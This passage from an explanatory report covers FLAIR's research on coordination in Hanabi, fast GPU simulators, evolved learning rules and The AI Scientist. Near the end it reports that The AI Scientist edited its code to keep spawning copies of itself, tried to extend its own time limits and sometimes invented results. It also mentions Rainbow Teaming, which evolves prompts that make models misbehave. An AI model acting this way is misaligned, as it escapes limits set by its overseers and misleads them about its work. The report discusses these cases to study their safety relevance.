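where B₀ is the belief derived from π₀, R is the immediate reward and V_{π₁} is the value of continuing with π₁ from the next state, s′. In self-play, the correct beliefs depend on the policy, which is itself still changing. Here, π₀ fixes them in advance. The values at the last move of the game are therefore fixed too, then those at the move before it, and so on back to the start. Hu and colleagues proved that each level has only one solution, which separate training runs should all find. The proof requires players to move in turn.

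A small game shows how self-play and Off-Belief Learning differ. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but Bob doesn't. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can guess which pet it is, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and take half a point. Self-play agents used the light as a code, but separate training runs could settle on opposite codes, so about half of all pairings across runs scored 10 and the rest −10. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning removed the barrier and reliably scored 5. Agents that treated their partner's future moves as random too, as the first level of an older approach does, ended the game for 1 point.

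Hu and colleagues then turned to two-player Hanabi. Their Clone Bot is a network trained to imitate people's games on an online platform.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

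Conventions seem to matter less in Hanabi than its reputation implies, since level-1 agents, which read nothing into a hint beyond its literal content, still score almost 21 points. Higher levels add about three more. Other-Play's low score with Clone Bot is a reason for caution about this conclusion. Other-Play's agents had mostly learned to understand each other, which did little to help them understand an imitation of a person.

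Foerster and his co-authors also tried other methods. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) trains each policy as the best reply to the policy one level below it. Trajectory diversity trains a set of agents to play differently from one another, and one more agent to work with all of them. Equivariant policies build the game's symmetries into the network, so swapping two colours in an agent's observations also swaps them in its actions.

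### Learning which conventions are interchangeable

At Oxford, Foerster's group returned to Other-Play and removed the need to supply the symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel et al., 2025) also broadened the definition of a symmetry to include any transformation that turns every policy that is optimal in self-play into another equally good one, even if it does not preserve the rules of the game. This covers many more of the conventions that a stranger might have learned.

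For Hanabi, each agent first trains six policies by ordinary self-play. It then swaps two actions and trains a network to relabel the observations so that the altered policies still score well. After trying 64 swaps, it keeps the 11 relabellings that best preserve the score and uses them for Other-Play. The average cross-play score rose to 21.64, compared with 8.61 for Other-Play with all 120 colour permutations and 4.02 for ordinary self-play.

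The score of 8.61 is far below the roughly 22 points that Other-Play had reached at Facebook. Muglich and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, so much of a cross-play score evidently depends on the algorithm and its settings. Off-Belief Learning's score of 23.76 is also higher, but it requires a simulator that can be restarted from imagined hands, and the new method does not need one.

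The results are less convincing in Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen in which players move at the same time. The cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28, and this fall accounts for most of the narrowing of the gap between them. The method also fails on the game with two levers and two rounds, because no relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch".

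### People and imitations of people

Good cross-play between agents trained by the same method is weak evidence that they will play well with people. In 2020, Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The members averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, which had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seed. Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 decks. Teams kept their points after losing their last life, which happened in 45% of the Other-Play games, so the Other-Play average would be lower under the official rules.

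Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, so FLAIR trained AI substitutes for human players. For the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a site for enthusiasts. They first trained networks to copy the human moves. These copies played badly in unfamiliar positions, and in three-player games they scored zero about 71% of the time. Further training by self-play, with a penalty for straying from the human style, cut the share of zero scores to 0.27%. The resulting "human proxies" still predicted the human move in two-player games 63% of the time.

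Outside researchers can download only 3,079 of the games. They have to register an experiment in advance and then get a single run of 1,000 games against the proxies, which stay on FLAIR's server so that nobody can train against them. The first average scores were:

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to an imitator (released games) | 19.41 | 11.89 |
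| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the site's conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| Imitation alone | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to an imitator (all games) | 22.59 | 18.80 |

Off-Belief Learning used no human games and came within 1.6 points of a method that used more than 100,000. This is the best evidence so far for Foerster's plan to work from first principles. But Dizdarević and colleagues had yet to test the proxies against live players. The proxies also imitate a particular community whose members learn a shared set of written conventions, and casual players may be quite different.

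Live tests have given some encouraging results. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), volunteers played anonymously with strangers, who were either experts with over 500 hours of experience or one of two AI agents. The volunteers scored higher with each agent than with the experts. But the number of games was small, and the experts were at a disadvantage because advanced players mostly play with people they know and rarely choose the two-player version.

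People also seem to expect hints to carry more than their literal meaning. *The Convention Gap* (2026) cites a 2019 study with 246 completed surveys. In that study, 41% of people who played with an agent that implied things through its hints thought it was human, compared with 24% of those whose agent simply chose the most informative hint.

A benchmark can also fail to test cooperation. For years, the standard benchmark for cooperative learning was SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. QMIX became well known for its results on SMAC. In the 2022 paper *SMACv2*, Benjamin Ellis, Foerster, Whiteson and others showed that agents could win some SMAC maps using little more than the time step as input. The battles started in much the same way each time, so a memorised sequence of moves was enough. SMACv2 randomises the units and their starting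 positions.

Hanabi doesn't have this flaw, since the deck changes every game and a player who ignores hints will soon run out of lives. But it is still a narrow test of cooperation with people, because everyone knows the rules, shares one goal and waits for their turn. None of these conditions holds reliably in traffic or a warehouse. People also adjust to a partner over time, whereas most of these agents stop learning after training. An agent that succeeds in Hanabi has shown that it can avoid private codes, which it will need to do almost anywhere, but it could still misjudge what a person wants or how quickly they will react.

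### Language models as partners

Language models can also fail to coordinate with unfamiliar partners, even though they have learned from human writing and share its conventions. Two benchmarks test them on the full game of Hanabi: *LLM-Hanabi* (2025), which also grades their reasoning about teammates, and *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), which includes cross-play. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, a study from BOLD, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used nine much simpler problems, including the game with the cat and the dog, to see more clearly why the models fail. They explained cross-play in the prompts and told the models to aim for a high score in it.

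Most models still tried to use the light. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that any code would be arbitrary, but then treated "on" as naturally meaning cat. GPT-5.2 treated it as naturally meaning dog. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, correctly paid to remove the barrier so that their partner could be certain of the animal. The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the barrier about 75% of the time to about 5%, and it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so its partner learned nothing from the signal.

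Most of these models were about a year old when the study appeared, but newer ones are not consistently better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, while GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2. The mistake matters for safety because the models were confident that a stranger would understand them and did not take an easy way to make sure.

Hayler and colleagues propose giving all agents the same short text of general principles for coordination, much as some developers give their models a written constitution. With such a text, the models consistently took the guaranteed 5 points. An automatic search found texts that could do better than handwritten ones. The problem that Treutlein and colleagues raised also applies here, because agents given a text stating that "on" means cat would score 10 every time without learning anything about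 coordinating with strangers. Developers who search for such texts automatically will have to test them on games not used in the search, and with partners that have not read them.

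## Fast simulators and machine-made research: from PureJaxRL to The AI Scientist

M-FOS has to play against thousands of opponents while they learn, and a cross-play table requires many separately trained agents. A university lab can only run such experiments if each training run takes little computing time. FLAIR's researchers cut that time by rewriting their simulators, then used the speed to search automatically for better learning algorithms. Some of them went on to automate the research.

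### The simulator and the agent on one chip

Most RL experiments used to run the simulator on an ordinary processor (CPU) and the agent's neural network on a graphics processor (GPU), which does thousands of simple calculations at once. At every step, observations had to be copied to the GPU and actions back to the CPU. This copying took time, and the GPU was idle for much of the experiment because the CPU could simulate only a few games at once.

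PureJaxRL, which Chris Lu wrote at FLAIR, runs the simulator, the agent and the learning algorithm on the GPU. Lu wrote all three in JAX, so they compile into a single program and no data has to leave the GPU between steps. JAX can also turn a program that trains one agent into one that trains thousands in parallel, each with its own random seed or settings.

On GitHub, Lu compared PureJaxRL with CleanRL, a popular set of RL programs that use the PyTorch library. PureJaxRL was 10 times faster on a single training run. On one GPU, it also trained 2,048 agents in half the time CleanRL needed for one, which makes it about 4,000 times as fast per agent.

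*JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) did the same for multi-agent RL, with versions of Hanabi, the Coin Game and a simplified StarCraft. On one Nvidia RTX 4090, a single run in a simple world of moving particles was 14 times faster than with existing libraries. With many runs in parallel, the speedup per run was up to 12,500 times. In another test, 1,024 runs of QMIX took 198 seconds, while PyMARL, the usual software, took 70 minutes for one.

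The larger speedups come almost entirely from parallelism. JaxMARL's Hanabi simulator is slower than the original when it plays a single game, at 1,400 steps per second compared with 2,100, but it reaches five million when it plays 10,000 games at once on an Nvidia A100. A researcher waiting for one long run therefore gets results about ten times faster, and only someone who needs many runs gets them thousands of times faster. In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2025), *Deep RL and the future of AI*, Foerster estimated that academic labs could run experiments about 1,000 times faster than before.

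The approach also has drawbacks. JAX requires array sizes to be fixed in advance, so the number of agents can't change during a game. Methods that learn from a large store of past experience quickly fill the GPU's memory. PQN, a later method from the lab, avoids this problem by not using such a store. Researchers may also start to prefer problems that suit the GPU. Foerster (2024) set aside the end of an invited talk, *Reinforcement Learning at the Hyperscale*, for the failure modes of relying on GPU simulators.

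### Kinetix and the choice of training tasks

Simulation this fast lets a single agent train on a very large number of tasks. Craftax, a 2024 JAX version of a survival game modelled on Minecraft, allowed a billion training steps in under an hour on one GPU. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) generated tens of millions of different physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. In every puzzle, the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping the green shape away from any red ones. The same goal works for puzzles involving a walking robot, a pinball machine or a lunar lander.

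But most random puzzles are either trivial or impossible, and the agent learns nothing from them. Someone, or some algorithm, has to pick out the useful ones. A well-known approach treats this as a contest between a teacher, who chooses the level θ, and a student with policy π:

min over π of max over θ of [U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π)]

U_θ is the expected reward on level θ, and π*_θ is the best possible policy for that level. The difference in brackets is the student's regret, or how much better it could have done. Regret is zero on an impossible level, because even the best policy fails, and on a level the student has mastered. If the contest reaches equilibrium, the student has minimised its maximum regret over all levels, which is why this is called "minimax regret".

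Nobody knows the best policy for each level, so practical methods have to estimate regret. One common estimate is the highest reward the agent has obtained on a level minus the reward it expects. If an agent always solves a level but still expects to fail, this estimate stays high and the agent keeps practising a level it can already solve.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) showed that this is a real problem. They collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The estimate above did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a level, and correlated slightly with how often the agent already succeeded. A second common estimate did a little better but was very noisy. Foerster co-authored this paper and two of the methods it criticises.

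Their replacement is much simpler. If the agent solves a level with probability p, its "learnability" is

p(1 − p)

Learnability is zero for levels the agent always or never solves, and highest, at 0.25, for those it solves half the time. The algorithm, Sampling For Learnability, typically tries 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains the agent on an equal mix of these and new random levels, and repeats the selection after 50 updates.

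In the single-robot version of the task, all the methods had similar average success over 10,000 solvable levels, but the new method did better when each agent was judged on its own worst levels. Rutherford and colleagues also tested an artificial version of the old approach that was given information about which levels were solvable, so it could calculate something close to the true regret. It did as well as the new method, so the old approach's problem seems to be its regret estimates rather than the theory.

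Learnability only works when each level ends in either success or failure and the simulator is deterministic. If a coin toss decided the outcome of a level, the success rate p would stay at one half, and the algorithm would keep choosing that level even though the agent could learn nothing from it. Kinetix meets both conditions, and Matthews and colleagues used learnability there because two older regret-based methods did no better in preliminary tests than choosing levels at random.

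After five billion training steps, their agent could solve most of the small handmade levels and some of the medium-sized ones without having seen them before. Progress on the large levels was slow and uneven. The training was more useful as preparation for learning a particular level. In one level, a car has to reverse away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level never reached the goal in a billion steps. The general agent reached it about 5% of the time before any training on the level, and reliably after a little. General training turned failure into success like this on only 2 of the 74 handmade levels.

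### Evolving a learning rule

Fast training also makes it practical to run searches in which each trial is a whole training run. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) used such a search to look for a better version of PPO.

Let r be the probability the new policy gives an action, divided by the probability the old policy gave it, and let A be the action's advantage. The agent should make actions with positive A more likely, but a large change based on a few games can ruin a policy. PPO therefore removes the incentive to change once r has moved a short distance from 1 in the desired direction. Lu and colleagues wrote the objective as

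r·A − f(r, A)

and searched for a better penalty f. As long as f is never negative, and both f and its slope are zero at r = 1, an idealised version of the algorithm is guaranteed to improve the policy at every update. The search can therefore try strange penalties without losing this guarantee, although real training only approximates the ideal.

They represented f as a small neural network that started close to PPO's penalty, and improved it with evolution strategies. Each of 672 generations had 32 variants, and each variant trained a simulated four-legged robot from scratch for 30 million steps. This comes to about 21,500 complete training runs, which took two days on four GPUs. Lu and colleagues then studied plots of the network and wrote down a formula with the same main features:

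f(r, A) = ReLU[(r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A / 2)] if A ≥ 0

f(r, A) = ReLU[log(r)·A − 0.6 tanh(log(r)·A / 0.6)] if A < 0

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For good actions, the incentive now fades gradually. When A = 1, an action whose probability has doubled still gets 79% of the full incentive, whereas PPO would give it none. For bad actions with A = −1, the rule lowers the probability until it reaches about 56% of its old value, and raises it again if it falls below that. The agent therefore keeps trying actions that currently look poor, in case its estimates are wrong.

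The formula beat PPO on most of the simulated robots, although Lu and colleagues had used only one of them in the search and did not retune any settings. But the search still needed a good human design to start from. When they started it from scratch instead of from PPO, the result was much worse, even with 350 specialised chips. They also warned that the formula might depend on details of the PPO code they had built on.

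The next step was to let a language model make the proposals. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Samuel Holt and others at Sakana AI, Oxford and Cambridge looked for new ways to train chatbots on preferences. The training data are pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. A loss function turns each pair into a number that training tries to reduce. The search worked as follows:

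1. GPT-4 saw some known loss functions with their scores, and wrote the code for a new one.
2. The system checked that the code ran, and sent any errors back to GPT-4.
3. It used the new loss to train a seven-billion-parameter model.
4. A language model graded the trained model's answers out of 10 on a standard set of questions, MT-Bench.
5. The score went into GPT-4's prompt for the next proposal.

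After about 100 proposals, the researchers chose one that also did well on other tasks and named it DiscoPOP. Let x measure how much more the model favours the better answer than it did before this training, with a scaling factor. The established method, direct preference optimisation, uses the loss log(1 + e^(−x)). DiscoPOP mixes this with a second loss:

(1 − s)·log(1 + e^(−x)) + s·e^(−x), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/0.05))

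The established loss dominates when x is negative, and the exponential one when it is positive. DiscoPOP scored 7.92 on MT-Bench, negligibly above the established method's 7.89. On AlpacaEval, its answers beat GPT-4's about 13% of the time, compared with 11% for the established method. The loss also has an odd shape that a person would probably have avoided, with a dip at about x = −0.12 and a small hump just above zero, so training can leave some pairs stuck in slightly the wrong order. This may be harmless or even helpful if those pairs were mislabelled, but it could also leave real mistakes uncorrected.

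Foerster also co-wrote Rainbow Teaming (2024), which uses a similar kind of search to test the safety of language models. It evolves a varied collection of prompts that make a model misbehave.

### EGGROLL and the case for more computation

Evolution strategies worked for Lu's penalty because the network was tiny. They normally take far too much GPU time for a large language model. Each member of the population needs its own random change to every parameter, and the GPU spends most of its time moving these numbers in memory.

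Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made the changes much smaller to store. Most of a neural network's parameters sit in large matrices. For a matrix M with m rows and n columns, their method, EGGROLL, draws two thin random matrices, Aᵢ with m rows and Bᵢ with n rows, each only k columns wide. It then updates M by

M ← M + (α/N) Σᵢ fᵢ Eᵢ, where Eᵢ = AᵢBᵢᵀ / √k

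Here fᵢ is the score of the model with parameters M + σEᵢ, N is the size of the population, σ sets the size of the changes, and α sets the size of the update. Changes that lead to high scores count for more in the sum. With k = 1, a change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix requires 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The GPU can also do the compute-heavy multiplication by M for the whole population together, then add a quick correction for each member. Each change is very restricted, but the sum of thousands of them can alter the matrix in any direction.

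EGGROLL trains a model at up to 91% of the speed at which the same hardware can run it on a large batch of inputs. When the population is large and the model has billions of parameters, this is about 100 times faster than training with ordinary evolution strategies.

An outside analysis, *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026), has since supported the central shortcut. Using a simplified model of the network, Kaya and Hashemi calculated that changes with k = 1 add only 0.098% to the sampling noise for a matrix 4,096 wide. They also halved the number of evaluations per random change. In 14 tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, their version was significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 and significantly worse in none.

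A 1.5-billion-parameter model that Sarkar and colleagues trained with EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle. GRPO, a common RL method for language models, reached 23% with the same hardware and time. The model was a recurrent type that needs little memory, which suits EGGROLL's large populations. The two methods did about equally well on the more common Transformer models.

Their most unusual experiment trained a small language model that uses only whole numbers, which ordinary backpropagation cannot handle directly. Trained with a population of just over a million, the model predicted text slightly better than a Transformer of similar size trained by backpropagation (3.40 bits per byte compared with 3.58, where lower is better), but training it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The Transformer was also a fairly weak baseline, since it was trained with plain gradient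 descent rather than one of the optimisers that developers normally choose.

This experiment bears on the question Foerster puts first among his research interests, which is what to do when human data run out but computers keep getting faster. He calls the answer "compute only scaling" and links it to computational self-improvement. With EGGROLL, larger populations improved the result even though the amount of text per update stayed the same, so computation did make up for a shortage of data. A small gain at 180 times the cost is a poor bargain today, but it would become a better one if chips kept getting cheaper and new text did not. Simulators such as Kinetix offer another route, since they can keep generating new tasks as long as there is money to run them.

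### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist extends the DiscoPOP loop from a single formula to a whole research paper. Chris Lu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and colleagues presented it in *The AI Scientist* (2024). Sakana AI led the project, with Chris Lu and Foerster from FLAIR and Cong Lu and Jeff Clune from the University of British Columbia. The first version worked in five stages:

1. A language model proposes ideas, rates them, and searches a database of papers to discard those that are not new.
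2. A coding assistant implements an idea by changing a small program that people have supplied.
3. The system runs up to five rounds of experiments, revising its plan after each, and plots the results.
4. It writes the paper section by section and looks for references.
5. A second program reviews the paper under the guidelines of a major conference.

Each generated paper cost less than $15. On 500 real conference submissions, the automated reviewer matched the official decisions 65% of the time, after adjusting for the larger number of rejections, compared with an estimated 66% for human reviewers. It gave the best of the generated papers a "weak accept". But matching the decisions on papers written by people doesn't show that the reviewer can detect a machine's mistakes, such as reporting a result that the experiment never produced.

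A second version, in 2025, no longer needed the starting program and explored many experiments in a branching search. The team picked three of its papers and sent them to a workshop at ICLR, another major conference, with the organisers' consent and ethical approval from the University of British Columbia. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from a machine, but not which. One paper got an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The team judged that none of the three would have been good enough for the main conference, which accepts a much smaller share of papers than workshops do. In 2026 *Nature* published the group's account of the whole project, including evidence that newer language models produced better papers.

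The most detailed independent test was much less favourable. Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart ran the first version for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025). Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. Its novelty check labelled well-known techniques as new, including micro-batching, a standard way of splitting up training data. The papers it produced cited few sources, most of them old, and some contained invented numbers or placeholder text. Beel and colleagues still considered the system a significant advance because each paper took so little human time and money.

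The developers had already conceded much of this. Their 2024 paper lists failed implementations, unfair comparisons and occasional invented results, and advises readers to treat the output as hints for further work. The second version addresses some of the criticism of the experiments, because it can abandon a failed branch and try another. The novelty check is harder to fix, because a keyword search finds papers that use the same words, and recognising an old idea under a new name requires knowledge of the field.

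The first version also behaved in ways that matter for safety. In one run, it changed its code so that the program kept starting new copies of itself. In others, when an experiment exceeded the time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Both behaviors can be explained as shortcuts to a finished experiment, without any intent to escape, but they show why such a system needs limits it cannot edit. The developers recommended running it in an isolated environment.

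Foerster puts more weight on openness. He told Cashin-Garbutt that sharing research with as many scientists as possible was "the only hope I have for AI safety", because defenders could then study the same tools as attackers. He also said that his lab's algorithms could solve only the tasks they were trained on. That is true of an agent trained with PureJaxRL, but much less true of The AI Scientist, which chooses its own experiments and whose code anyone can download.

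By late 2026, AI systems do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies and can undoubtedly run machine-learning experiments without help. It is less clear how often they can invent a method that works beyond the problem they developed it on. DiscoGen, which FLAIR researchers released in 2026, tests this by applying the idea behind Kinetix to research. It generates millions of tasks in which an agent has to write a missing part of a learning algorithm, such as the loss function or the optimiser, and scores the result on data the agent did not use. An agent can't do well by remembering published answers to a few familiar benchmarks. But every task comes with a question and a score, which researchers usually have to find themselves.
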